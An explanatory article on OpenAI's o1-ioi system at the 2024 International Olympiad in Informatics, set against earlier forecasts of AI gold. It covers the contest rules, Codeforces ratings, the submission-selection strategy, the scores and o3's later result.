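# OpenAI's o1 and o1-ioi at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, compared with earlier forecasts

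## The contest and what forecasters expected, 2022 to August 2024

In September 2024 the AI company OpenAI entered its o1-ioi system in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a yearly programming contest for secondary-school students. It scored 213 of 600 points, just short of a bronze medal. OpenAI reported in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) that the same system scored 362.14 points, above the gold threshold, when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem instead of the 50 that contestants get.

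Since 2022, people had been forecasting when an AI would win gold at the IOI. They copied the contest's rules into their questions almost line by line, so this section starts with the rules.

### The olympiad

Each country may send four students, usually the winners of a national selection. The IOI lists two competition days for the 2024 contest in Alexandria, Egypt, with three problems each day. According to ko_osaga (2024), a student coach who attended, these were 3 and 5 September, and contestants had five hours each day, from 9 a.m. to 2 p.m. Each problem is worth up to 100 points.

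The scoring gives credit for partial solutions. Under the IOI 2022 rules, every problem is divided into subtasks, which are restricted versions of the problem, such as one with smaller inputs or only a special case. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test case there, so a single failure usually loses the subtask's points. But the contestant keeps the best result for each subtask across all submissions. In the rules' example, one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant gets 30 + 40 = 70, although neither program scores 70 by itself. A bad submission doesn't lower the contestant's score, but it uses up one of the fifty allowed.

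After each submission, the contestant sees only a score per subtask and, where the program fell short, the number of one failed test case with a reason such as wrong output or too much time. The test data stays hidden, and trying to reconstruct it from the feedback counts as cheating. For most of the five hours, a contestant may submit to a given problem only once a minute, and the organisers of IOI 2024 kept the limit of 50 submissions per problem. Contestants may not use the internet, and even a single "ping" to another machine can lead to disqualification.

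Roughly half the contestants win a medal, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio of about 1:2:3. About one contestant in twelve therefore wins gold, or some 30 people a year.

### Codeforces and its percentiles

Most of the evidence forecasters had about AI came from Codeforces, a website that runs live programming contests and rates its competitors. The ratings work much like chess Elo ratings, rising when someone finishes higher than expected from their past results. Codeforces contests draw thousands of entrants of every level and, unlike the IOI, penalize wrong submissions.

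AI developers often report Codeforces results as percentiles, which are hard to interpret without knowing the comparison group. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, tested AlphaCode, a system from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, on ten contests from December 2021 and found that on average 54.3% of entrants did better. From the same results they estimated a rating of 1238, which put AlphaCode in the top 28% of users who had entered any contest in the previous six months. The same results therefore placed it at about the 46th percentile among contest entrants and the 72nd among recently active users. OpenAI's 2025 paper puts a nearly identical rating, 1258, at the 62nd percentile.

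Neither group resembles an IOI field. In *IOI vs CF performance*, the Codeforces user Arpa (2024) looked up the ratings of that year's contestants. The median gold medallist was rated 2469, the median silver medallist 2274 and the median bronze medallist 2082. Rating and final place correlated at −0.83, so Codeforces ratings are a decent guide to IOI results, although one silver medallist was rated only 1501. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was 844 points below the median bronze medallist's. By the Elo formula, someone that far behind finishes ahead about once in 130 contests. Forecasters in 2022 did not have these figures, but Arpa had already published similar ones for IOI 2019, and anyone who knew the contest knew that the "median competitor" on Codeforces was a long way from a medal.

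### What AI had managed by the end of 2023

DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode*, published on 2 February 2022, placed the system at about the level of the median competitor and "far from winning competitions". Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, who had been sceptical beforehand, compared AlphaCode to "a promising new competitor".

AlphaCode generated many candidate programs for each problem, sometimes a million or more, and ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them. A second model then wrote extra test inputs, and AlphaCode grouped the programs that gave the same outputs on them, on the theory that correct programs agree while wrong ones fail in many different ways. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to ten in all.

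Two of the findings bear on the later IOI forecasts. When Li, Choi and colleagues lifted the cap of ten submissions, AlphaCode's average placing improved only from the top 54.3% to the top 48.8%, and it used 28.8 submissions per solved problem instead of 2.4. The share of problems solved also grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each equal gain required multiplying the computation. More computation alone was not going to win AlphaCode a gold medal. A better model would gain more from each extra sample, though, so the question was how fast the models would improve.

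OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) looked discouraging. GPT-4 outscored about 90% of human candidates on a simulated bar exam, but its Codeforces rating was 392, below the 5th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had rated 260, also below the 5th percentile, so GPT-4 improved much less on Codeforces than on the bar exam. On Leetcode, a site with practice questions for programming interviews, the gains were mostly on easy problems. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, compared with 12 for GPT-3.5, and 3 of 45 hard ones, compared with none. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specifically for any of these tests, and the model ran without AlphaCode's mass sampling and selection, so the results were better evidence about general chatbots than about what a dedicated effort could do.

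In December 2023, Leblond and colleagues' *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* described a successor to AlphaCode that used Google's Gemini models to write and score programs. With at most ten submissions per problem, it solved 43% of 77 problems from 12 contests, compared with 25% for the first AlphaCode. Leblond and colleagues estimated that it did better than 85% of entrants. It needed about 100 samples per problem to match AlphaCode's performance with a million.

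The 85%, like the 54%, should be read with caution. The contests came from Codeforces' division 2, which is meant for weaker competitors, or from the mixed division "1+2". Leblond and colleagues placed the system on the border between the Codeforces ranks "Expert" and "Candidate Master", a rating of 1900. That is below the median bronze medallist's rating in Arpa's table and below the lowest gold medallist's rating, 2029. But the system was within reach of a medal, which AlphaCode had not been 22 months earlier.

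Newer systems have far surpassed all of these. An OpenAI system reached a gold-level score at IOI 2025 under the 50-submission cap, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal level score*. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) reported that their system GrandCode placed first in three contests. At the 2026 AtCoder contest, an OpenAI model solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human competitors solved, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition*.

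### The terms of the questions

Metaculus is a website where users forecast events by assigning probabilities to them. Its question 12467, *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, opened on 13 September 2022. A trader later copied the question's resolution criteria, the rules that decide the answer, into the comments on a related Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI*.

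Forecasters had to predict when an AI system would first reach a gold-medal score on "an IOI test". The wording does not require an official entry in the contest. A laboratory could run the test itself, and the question would resolve to the date its system succeeded.

The test had to be the latest IOI at the time, which prevented anyone from claiming gold on an older and perhaps easier contest. Problems from one September stayed eligible until the next year's contest, so a model that did not exist in September could still take the test in December.

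The AI could use the problem statements as well as "test data and supplementary materials". The quoted phrase probably means the example cases and sample graders that contestants download with each problem, although read literally it would also give the AI the test data that the IOI hides from students during the contest.

The AI could submit up to 50 solutions, with limited feedback similar to what students see. (The clause does not say "per problem", but the IOI's rules do.) It had five hours for each set of three problems and no other limit on computation. Under these clauses, a laboratory could use a whole data centre to write a million programs in five hours, provided that it submitted no more than 50 for each problem. A system could therefore generate a correct program and still fail because it did not select that program for submission.

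Under the criteria, the AI could not use the internet during the test. It had to follow the latest official rules, with those of IOI 2022 as the reference, except for rules that make no sense for a computer program, such as a compulsory handshake with the jury. Metaculus would decide doubtful cases.

Finally, the problems could not be in the system's training set, the system could not use any data uploaded after the latest competition, and both conditions had to be "reasonably verifiable". The criteria do not say who would verify them. For a model trained on much of the internet, verification would in practice rely heavily on what the developer said about when the training data ended.

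Manifold, a prediction market that runs mainly on play money, offered yes/no bets on the same question. The price of a YES share serves as the traders' joint probability. There were separate markets for gold before 2025, before 2026 and before 2027, and each would resolve YES if the Metaculus question resolved to a date before its deadline. Their descriptions summarize the Metaculus terms and describe gold as "top ~30 human performance". The person who wrote them at first also required the AI to be public before the contest, but soon replaced that condition with a ban on training data from the contest and offered to compensate anyone who had already traded. The change made a YES resolution easier to reach, because a system that its developer kept secret until after the IOI could now count.

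### What the forecasters expected

Very few forecast figures from before September 2024 survive. The Metaculus page shows that 42 people forecast over the life of the question and where they stood at the end, but no history of the median is available from 2022 to August 2024. The "before 2026" market opened only after the 2024 contest, at a trader's request. The "before 2027" market has no dated price from the period. One trader also set up markets on bronze and silver, which would have been ideal for judging a system that narrowly missed bronze, but no record of them has been found.

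An undated comment on the remaining market, "before 2025", quotes a "current probability of 40.15%". A bot that used GPT-4 to place bets posted it, so it must be later than GPT-4's release in March 2023. It appears below a comment about the AIMO Prize, an award for AI in mathematics announced that November. So at some point between spring and autumn 2023, the market put the chance of an AI winning IOI gold by the end of 2024 at about 40%. The bot estimated that this was slightly too low and bet 10 units of play money on YES. Its comment said that reaching the top 8% of a preselected field is much harder than reaching the median of an open one, but it also cited the speed of recent progress.

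The 40% is a weak measure of what the crowd believed, because one trader could move the market's price sharply. An earlier copy of the market's page includes an exchange from before GPT-4 in which a trader called L explained a "huge spike" in the price. L had just discovered the market, had strong opinions and did not bother to trade discreetly.

L argued for YES mostly from the trend, and wrote that other traders had "an impressive ability to ignore the trajectory in front of your eyes". The main opponent, jonsimon, replied that AI had become superhuman only in closed games, where a program can produce unlimited high-quality training data by playing against itself, and that programming "doesn't really fall into that category". This was the most substantial argument on the page, and I think it was half right. Programming has no opponent to play against, but a computer can run a program against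 test cases and mark it right or wrong without human help, which gives a training process much of what self-play gives it in chess or Go. OpenAI's 2025 paper likewise calls competitive programming problems "objectively gradable".

When GPT-4 came out, jonsimon took its Codeforces result as a "definite reason to update towards No", writing that it had not improved on GPT-3.5 "at all". That was an overstatement, since GPT-4's rating was 132 points higher, but both models were still near the bottom of the scale. A trader on the YES side answered that language models seem to have "sharp phase transitions" on individual tasks, so one model can be hopeless at a task and the next good at it. This trader thought the next large model might be very strong, especially with some fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task), and was "aiming for 50-50".

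The GPT-4 report contained evidence both for and against predictable progress. OpenAI had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of short Python exercises, which suggests smooth and foreseeable progress. It also warned in the report that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". If that warning applied to contest programming, GPT-4's rating of 392 in early 2023 was a poor guide to how models would perform in late 2024.

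By around the end of 2023, the price had fallen from 40% to 12%. The lower figure comes from the earlier copy of the page, which shows a small purchase of YES at 12% next to the comment about the AIMO Prize. The trader who posted news of the prize had taken it as a reason for optimism, until another pointed out that it was for the mathematics olympiad. Part of the fall would have come simply from the passage of time, since IOI 2023 had passed without an AI gold and only about a year remained. None of the surviving comments mentions AlphaCode 2, although its reported 85th percentile was the best evidence yet for YES.

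In the January 2024 post *Which AI feat would be most impressive?*, silxi (2024), a user of the competitive programming site Codeforces, listed IOI gold alongside winning a Codeforces contest outright and asked how soon, "if ever", an AI would manage either. No dated market price or median forecast is available for the months between that post and the contest in Alexandria.

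## September 2024: the o1 release and how o1-ioi was built

On 12 September 2024, a week after the second day of the olympiad, OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, and reported in the same post that a specially trained version had entered the IOI.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) described o1 as a language model that works through a problem in writing, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and whatever led to good results becomes more likely next time. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when the first one fails. Users saw only a summary of the chain of thought, which the model wrote.

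The most useful part of the post for forecasters was probably a pair of charts plotting o1's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, against computation. OpenAI varied the amount of reinforcement learning in one chart and the time spent thinking about each question in the other, and accuracy rose smoothly in both. The computation axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain required multiplying the computation, as with AlphaCode's samples. But OpenAI could now also improve results with more reinforcement learning or longer thinking, in addition to drawing more samples. Both charts cover only mathematics, not programming, as does the similar figure in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*.

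GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems. o1 solved 74% with one answer per problem, and 93% when OpenAI generated 1,000 answers per problem and used a learned scoring function to choose among them. o1-ioi also used a scoring function of this kind.

### What users received

The post opened with the claim that o1 "ranks in the 89th percentile" on Codeforces questions, but users could not try that model yet. In the product announcement, OpenAI (2024) offered subscribers an early version, o1-preview, and attributed the 89th percentile to "the next model update". It also released o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, which OpenAI (2024) described in a third post that day.

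| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile given by OpenAI | Available on 12 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th | Yes |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd | Yes |
| o1-mini | 1650 | about 86th | Yes |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th | No |
| o1-ioi | 1807 | 93rd | No |

The models' names were easy to confuse. VentureBeat's *Forget GPT-5* (2024) credited o1-preview with the 89th percentile, 27 points too high, and The Decoder gave o1 a rating of 1807, which belonged to o1-ioi. Of the models that people could use, o1-mini came closest to o1's headline result, even though it was the cheaper model. Its rating was 23 points below o1's and 392 above o1-preview's.

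The full o1 reached ChatGPT subscribers on 5 December, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches full o1 model with 34% reduced error rate* (2024). Two weeks later OpenAI showed a chart, which Willison (2024) recorded live in *Live blog*, that gave o1 a rating of 1891. The ratings for o1-preview and o1-mini were unchanged from September, so OpenAI had either improved o1 since then or tested it under different settings. If the numbers are comparable, the general model had overtaken the September rating of the version trained specially for programming. OpenAI's 2025 paper still uses the older figure for o1, 1673.

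### What the 89th percentile means

OpenAI described the comparison group only loosely, as "human competitors" or programmers who compete on Codeforces. The figures suggest it meant active users of the site, ranked by rating. *2024 Codeforces Rating Distribution* (123gjweq2, 2024) covers 89,352 people who had competed in the previous six months and entered at least six contests in all. Their median rating was 1143, and a rating of 1900 was at the 94th percentile. This fits well with OpenAI's figures, which put 1807 at the 93rd.

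Leaving out people with fewer than six contests removes many beginners, which lowers the percentile for any given rating. This may partly explain why o1-preview's percentile was about ten points lower than AlphaCode's at nearly the same rating. OpenAI's own percentiles may not be fully consistent either, since in its posts the 23 rating points between o1-mini and o1 correspond to three percentiles, and the next 134 points to only four.

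If o1 was at the 89th percentile of a group of that size, nearly 10,000 active users had higher ratings. The IOI has a few hundred contestants, and most of its medallists would be among those users. By Arpa's figures for the 2024 contestants, o1 was rated 409 points below the median bronze medallist. A contestant rated that far below another finishes ahead about 9% of the time. For o1-ioi, rated 1807, the chance would be about 17%.

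o1's rating was still far above the 392 that GPT-4 received in March 2023. The two ratings may have been measured differently, but a rise of almost 1,300 points in 18 months is too large for that to explain. The Manifold trader who had expected a sudden jump was broadly right.

### How OpenAI calculated the ratings

OpenAI estimated these ratings by simulating past contests rather than entering live ones. The contests were from December 2023 and 2024, after the models' training data ended, and OpenAI worked out where each model would have finished. To check further that the models had not seen the problems, it searched the training data for them with a tool that compares texts by meaning. It allowed ten submissions per problem and ran each program on the full set of tests, with time and memory limits like those on the contest site.

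These conditions are slightly easier than the real ones. During a Codeforces contest, contestants see results only from preliminary tests, so a program can seem correct and then fail the full tests after the contest, when it is too late to fix. A model that sees results from the full tests can try again if its program fails. In the appendix to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI acknowledged this difference but noted that the preliminary tests in Division 1, the harder contests, are usually strong enough to catch most errors.

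To get from a contest score to a rating, OpenAI first found the model's place among the people who had entered. It then looked for the rating that made the model's places across all the contests most likely, using the Elo formula. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With o1-ioi's rating of 1807 as R_A and o1's rating of 1673 as R_B, the exponent is −134/400 = −0.335, and 10 to that power is about 0.46. The formula therefore gives o1-ioi a probability of 1/1.46, or about 68%, of finishing ahead of o1 in a contest. OpenAI wrote in its release post that o1-ioi "far exceeded" both GPT-4o and o1. That is a fair description of its lead over GPT-4o, but it overstates its lead over o1.

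The formula in OpenAI's paper lacks the "1 +". This must be a misprint, because without it two equal competitors would each have a 100% chance of beating the other, and o1-ioi's chance against o1 would be 216%.

Codeforces itself extends the formula to contests with thousands of entrants. Mike Mirzayanov (2015), in *Open Codeforces Rating System*, explained that the site calculates an expected place for each person by adding up everyone else's chances of finishing ahead, plus one. It then compares that with the person's actual place, and OpenAI's method follows much the same logic. If each human entrant counts as one opponent whom the model either beat or lost to, the most likely rating for a single contest is the one at which the expected place equals the actual place. (This follows from setting the derivative of the log-likelihood to zero: the number of opponents beaten must equal the sum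 of the chances of beating them.)

OpenAI averaged the results so that contests with more entrants would not count for more. It also tested the method on people with known ratings, and the estimates matched. OpenAI's estimate uses all the contests at once, while a live rating moves only part of the way after each contest and can take a while to catch up with someone's ability.

The appendix gives some details only for o3, the later model. The most important is how OpenAI treated speed. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at the same time. OpenAI therefore ignored o3's real speed and gave it the median score of the people who had solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. OpenAI does not say whether it did this for o1 and o1-ioi. The appendix also lists which problems o3 solved in each contest, but not which ones the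 earlier models solved, so outsiders cannot recalculate the 1673 or the 1807 or see whether those ratings came mainly from easy problems.

Codeforces soon restricted the use of AI in its live contests, which would have been the obvious way to check. On 14 September, two days after the release, Mirzayanov (2024) wrote in *Rule Restricting the Use of AI* that neural networks had recently struggled with the site's simplest tasks and were now "reaching new heights". The new rule applied to everyone in all rated contests, including unofficial participants.

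### How OpenAI trained o1-ioi

OpenAI built o1-ioi by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. The extra training aimed to improve the model's C++ and teach it to write answers in the format the IOI accepts. o1 could already run code while working on a problem. After the extra training, o1-ioi could write a C++ program, run it and revise it based on what went wrong, all within a single sample. OpenAI did not publish how many problems or how much computation the training used.

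This training raised the Codeforces rating from 1673 to 1807. The other part of the system was a human-designed procedure for generating a very large number of programs and choosing which to submit.

### From 10,000 programs to 50 submissions

The choice of which programs to submit mattered because random picks could easily miss the correct ones. If one in 200 of the model's programs for a subtask were correct, a batch of 10,000 would contain about 50 correct programs, but 50 random picks would include at least one of them only 22% of the time. In practice the odds would be worse, because the 50 submissions have to cover all the subtasks of a problem.

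OpenAI first split each problem into its subtasks. For each subtask, it gave the model a separate version of the problem statement that left out information about the others. This suits the IOI's scoring by subtask, because the model could write a simple program for a restricted case without having to solve the full problem.

It then generated 10,000 programs for either each subtask or each problem; the paper is inconsistent about which. It gives the per-subtask figure in its description of the method and in a later comparison with o3, but the per-problem figure in its account of the contest. For a problem with five subtasks, the total would be 50,000 programs in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The difference also matters for the later test, which allowed 10,000 submissions per problem. OpenAI could submit every program if the model wrote 10,000 per problem, but would still have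 to leave most of them out if the model wrote 10,000 per subtask.

OpenAI next had to sort the programs without knowing the right answers. It had the model write small programs that produce random test inputs for a subtask. Some inputs could break the subtask's rules, for example by being too large, so the model also wrote validators, which are programs that check whether an input is allowed. An input counted as valid if at least 75% of the validators accepted it. This threshold allowed for a few faulty validators but would not help if most of them shared the same mistake.

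OpenAI used 256 such inputs per subtask and put programs in the same cluster if they gave identical outputs on every one. AlphaCode had grouped its programs in a similar way. There is little point in submitting two programs from the same cluster, even if their code looks different, because they will probably pass or fail together. The method works less well when a problem has several acceptable answers, since two correct programs can then give different outputs and end up in different clusters.

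Each program also received a score based on a learned function's estimate of its quality, whether it produced errors on the generated inputs, and whether it failed the public test cases supplied with the problem. A cluster's score was the average of its programs' scores, minus a penalty for each submission already made from that cluster. After a failure, the system would therefore tend to try a different idea instead of another version of the same one. OpenAI set the weight of each penalty by trying random combinations on problems from earlier IOIs, simulating the whole submission process each time.

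The system took the subtasks in turn, starting with the hardest, and submitted the best program from the best cluster for each. OpenAI doesn't explain this order, but a program that solves the hardest subtask often solves easier ones too, which saves submissions. Once a subtask had full marks, the system stopped submitting programs for it.

o1-ioi also used solved subtasks to rule out candidate programs for harder ones. Suppose that one subtask allows only lists of up to 100 numbers and another allows lists of any length. Once a program has full marks on the first, its outputs on short lists are very probably right. Any candidate for the second subtask that gives different outputs on short lists is almost certainly wrong, and the system can discard it without using up a submission.

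The Metaculus terms allowed all of this, since they did not require the model to devise its own strategy.

### How much selection helped on Codeforces

The rating of 1807 that OpenAI published in September was for o1-ioi without the selection procedure. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* later reported two more ratings. Just discarding programs that failed the public tests raised the rating to 2092, at the 96th percentile, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, at the 98th.

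Selection therefore added 407 points, three times as much as the extra training. About 70% of that came from the simple filter, which runs each program on the examples, as a careful student would before submitting. The more complex clustering and scoring added the other 122 points. Most Codeforces problems are not divided into subtasks, however, so these results are little evidence of how well the parts of the strategy that OpenAI designed around the IOI's scoring worked.

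With its full strategy, o1-ioi had a simulated rating of 2214, between the medians for bronze medallists (2082) and silver medallists (2274) in Arpa's table. That rating suggested o1-ioi would win a medal in Alexandria, but under the contest's rules it narrowly missed bronze. The simulated rating may have been too high, or six problems may have been too few for the rating to predict the result well.

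## The scores on the IOI 2024 problems, September 2024 to February 2025

o1-ioi earned its 213 points in the contest itself. The IOI committee let OpenAI enter, and Wael Ewida, a member of the IOI's technical committee, hosted a portal where OpenAI could submit programs under the same conditions as the students. OpenAI thanked them both in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. The matching conditions did not extend to hardware, of course. A student works on one program at a time on one computer, while o1-ioi wrote thousands of programs for each problem.

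### Four points short of bronze

The IOI lists these medals for 2024:

| Medal | Lowest score | Number awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 359.71 | 34 |
| Silver | 289.31 | 62 |
| Bronze | 216.97 | 93 |

o1-ioi missed bronze by 3.97 points, so one more small subtask would probably have been enough. It was nowhere near gold, which would have taken another 147 points. Saengja, in *o1-ioi and o3 in competitive programming*, classed the result as an honourable mention, the award below bronze. Saengja won bronze at IOI 2013 and has coached students for the contest, but was not confident of winning a medal on the 2024 problems.

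OpenAI put o1-ioi's score in the 49th percentile, which looks slightly too high. The official results list 362 contestants. All 189 medallists scored at least 216.97, so at most 173 contestants, or 47.8%, scored lower than o1-ioi.

OpenAI did not say whom it compared the system with, and the official counts differ. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2024) give 370 contestants for the first day and 353 when the team leaders confirmed the results. The 353 is probably the 362 minus the nine students who competed remotely. If all nine won medals, then so did 180 of the 353 students on site, and the other 49.0% did not. Using 370 gives 48.9%, if the extra eight won no medals. OpenAI may have used one of these groups, and the discrepancy is only a few places anyway.

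o1-ioi could place in the middle of the IOI despite a rating above 93% of Codeforces users, because most of those users would never have qualified for the olympiad.

### What selection added

With the selection strategy, the score was 213 points. OpenAI calculated that 50 programs picked at random would have scored 156 on average, 61 short of bronze. Part of the 57-point difference could be luck, since 213 is the result of a single run and 156 is an average over many possible picks.

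When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem and dropped the selection strategy, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold threshold. That is 206 points more than random picking scored, and the selection strategy had recovered about 28% of this gap. OpenAI says o1-ioi generated the programs behind the 362.14 during the olympiad. If so, its samples in Alexandria already included programs worth another 149 points, but the system did not select them.

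In March 2025, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) provided an outside check on scores under the 50-submission limit. The project, which aims to reproduce the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in the open, tested more than 40 models on the same six problems. For each subtask, it generated 50 programs and chose which to submit using a strategy modelled on OpenAI's. No model reached bronze, though the general o1 model came very close.

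That makes 213 points easy to believe. It also suggests that o1-ioi's special training and huge number of samples had not bought a lasting advantage, since o1 ended up in about the same place with a small fraction of the samples. (The comparison is a little unfair to o1-ioi, because Hugging Face presumably used the o1 released in December, which had a higher Codeforces rating than the September model.)

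### What 10,000 submissions measured

In the live contest, o1-ioi had to choose which programs to submit without knowing which were correct. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it no longer had to choose. OpenAI could keep submitting programs and rely on the grader to identify the correct ones, because the IOI does not deduct points for failed submissions. The score of 362.14 therefore measures what the samples contained, not o1-ioi's ability to tell correct programs from wrong ones.

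No human contestant could make 10,000 submissions on one problem, as OpenAI allowed o1-ioi to do. Jakub Łącki, who presented the contest rules to the team leaders, told them that students very rarely reach even the limit of 50. On the first day, 370 contestants together made just over 8,000 submissions on three problems. Under the usual rule of one submission per minute, 10,000 submissions would have taken almost seven days.

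Still, the relaxed score is good evidence about what the model can produce. AlphaCode gained very little when DeepMind lifted its submission limit, because its samples mostly lacked correct programs for the harder problems. Saengja took o1-ioi's score to mean that the model "knows" a solution "very deep" inside its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and that further training could make it produce such solutions more readily.

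The programs support this reading. The Codeforces user yummy, a member of OpenAI's reasoning team, published them soon after the release. There are only ten, and a system able to recognise them would have won gold with 10 of its 300 permitted submissions.

### Where the 362.14 points came from

| Problem | Score | Programs behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nile | 100 | One, with full marks |
| Message | 79.64 | One, with full marks on subtask 1 and part of subtask 2 |
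| Tree | 30 | Two, worth 17 and 13 |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 | Two, worth 34 and 10 |
| Mosaic | 37 | Two, worth 22 and 20, with 5 points in common |
| Sphinx's Riddle | 71.5 | Two, worth 50 and 43, with overlapping subtasks |

The last row shows how two incomplete programs can combine. In IOI's *Sphinx's Riddle*, the contestant's program must work out the hidden colours of the nodes in a network. It can temporarily recolour some of the nodes and learn how many connected single-colour regions result. The five subtasks are worth 3, 7, 33, 21 and 36 points. A program gets half of a subtask's points if it finds only which neighbouring nodes share a colour.

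One of o1-ioi's programs earned half the points on each of the five subtasks, for a total of 50. The other solved the first three subtasks completely, for 3 + 7 + 33 = 43 points. Taking the better result on each subtask gives 43 points for the first three and 28.5 (half of 21 + 36) for the last two, a total of 71.5.

o1-ioi's results only partly matched the students' on which problems were hard. Commenters in ko_osaga's thread counted 82 full solutions of Nile and only five of Tree, and o1-ioi also did better on Nile than on Tree. On Hieroglyphs, however, its 44 points would have placed it fourth among the contestants on site, according to a reply to yummy. On Mosaic, by contrast, it scored only 37 points, even with 10,000 attempts. Japan's delegation had objected to that problem beforehand as too simple, and the team leaders accepted it by only 43 votes to 32.

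The total was 2.43 points above the gold threshold. OpenAI checked the scores on a mirror, a copy of the contest that a Codeforces user maintains, rather than on the graders in Alexandria. A program that runs close to the time limit can pass on one machine and fail on another, and losing a single subtask could have put the total below gold.

The gold threshold also depended on penalties given to three contestants. The organisers disqualified one and halved the second-day scores of the other two because they had brought phones into the contest hall. All three were on the Chinese team, according to ko_osaga's commenters. A commenter in sberens's thread about o1 joked that OpenAI would have missed gold without the penalties, which could well be true. Gold goes to roughly the top twelfth of the field, so three more high scores could have moved the cutoff up by as many as three places.

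### The doubts on Codeforces

Reactions in sberens's thread ranged from alarm to disbelief. One user had not expected such a result "even in the next 4 years". Another thought that IOI gold, even with unlimited submissions, was far more impressive than a rating of 1800, but wanted to see the code, the score on each problem and details of the extra training. yummy's post provided the code and the scores. Questions about the computing power used and the distribution of scores among the 10,000 programs went unanswered there.

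Several commenters suspected that the model had seen the test problems in training, and one wrote that "training on test is all you need!" That concern was reasonable for the simulated Codeforces contests, which used old problems, but much less so for the IOI score of 213 points, because the IOI problems were new when o1-ioi received them.

New problems can resemble old ones. Before the second day, Poland's delegation pointed out that Hieroglyphs was similar to a task from its national olympiad seven years earlier, and other delegations said Mosaic was similar to a problem on the contest site AtCoder. Students who had practised on those older problems shared any advantage this gave o1-ioi, and the model's poor result on Mosaic suggests it gained little from the resemblance.

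One commenter thought that o1-ioi's program for *Message* was wrong and had passed the grader by luck, which could happen with 10,000 attempts. In this problem, Aisha sends Basma packets of 31 bits, but an adversary can change the bits in 15 fixed positions. Aisha knows which positions these are, but Basma does not. The program starts by using four packets to establish one safe position that both of them know, and the commenter believed that its method for finding this position was unsound.

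The program is correct. Four packets put four bits in each position, which allows exactly 16 patterns, and the program gives each of the 16 safe positions a different one. The adversary controls the other 15 positions and can copy at most 15 of the patterns, so at least one pattern appears only once. That pattern must be in a safe position, because the safe positions contain all 16. Basma looks for such a pattern, and Aisha can do the same because she sees each packet as it arrives.

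The program then uses the safe position to send the list of compromised ones, while the other safe positions carry parts of the message. It needs 71 packets for the longest messages, by a count from the published code, and lost points only because full marks require fewer. A commenter in ko_osaga's thread described a 70-packet solution with the same four-packet opening, so human solvers also knew the approach o1-ioi had found. The critic conceded "1-0 for the AI against me" and withdrew the objection.

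Another user asked yummy whether o1-ioi could have avoided the 10,000 submissions by stress testing, a standard technique in which a programmer writes a second, slow but simple program for the same problem and compares the two programs' answers on small inputs. In reply, yummy pointed to the tests in OpenAI's selection strategy and added that it would be "super cool" if an AI could one day do this without added human heuristics.

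A more sceptical commenter in sberens's thread did not expect systems that generate 1,000 solutions and narrow them down to reach grandmaster level, which starts at a Codeforces rating of 2400. The commenter argued that hard problems take several steps of reasoning, so the chance of getting every step right shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

### o3 on the same problems

Five months later, OpenAI reported results for o3, its next reasoning model, that went against the sceptic's view. An early version of o3 had a simulated Codeforces rating of 2724, 510 points above o1-ioi with its full selection strategy. It had also learned to stress test, as yummy had wished. When an answer was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow brute-force program and compared its output with that of the fast one. It learned to do this during reinforcement learning, without OpenAI designing the procedure.

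OpenAI then ran a later version of o3 on the six IOI 2024 problems, and it scored 395.64 points with 50 submissions per problem. That is 36 points above the gold threshold and 183 above o1-ioi's live score.

OpenAI used a much simpler procedure for o3 than for o1-ioi. It gave o3 each problem whole instead of splitting it into subtasks, and drew 1,024 samples per problem instead of 10,000 or more. It then submitted the 50 samples on which o3 had spent the most computation, without clustering or generated tests.

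OpenAI presents this as a result without hand-built strategies, which is nearly right. People did choose the rule of submitting the samples with the most thinking, and the rule may have mattered, since samples in which o3 tested and corrected its program would tend to be long. OpenAI gave no score for 50 random o3 samples to compare with the 156 points, so the rule's contribution is unknown. It also didn't break down the 395.64 by problem. But the rule isn't specific to the IOI or even to programming, and o3 beat o1-ioi's relaxed score with only 50 submissions. This suggests that o3 produced high-scoring programs often enough, or recognised them well enough, for a simple rule to find them, whereas o1-ioi's were scattered among thousands of failures.

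Contamination is a more serious concern for this score than for the live one, because solutions were public by the time of the test. A commenter in ko_osaga's thread had posted full-mark programs for all three first-day problems during the olympiad. OpenAI wrote that the olympiad took place after the model's training data ended, and that a search had confirmed that the problems were not in the training set. It also said that this version of o3 had more recent training data than the one it tested on Codeforces, but did not say when that data ended. Outsiders cannot verify the cutoff or the search result.

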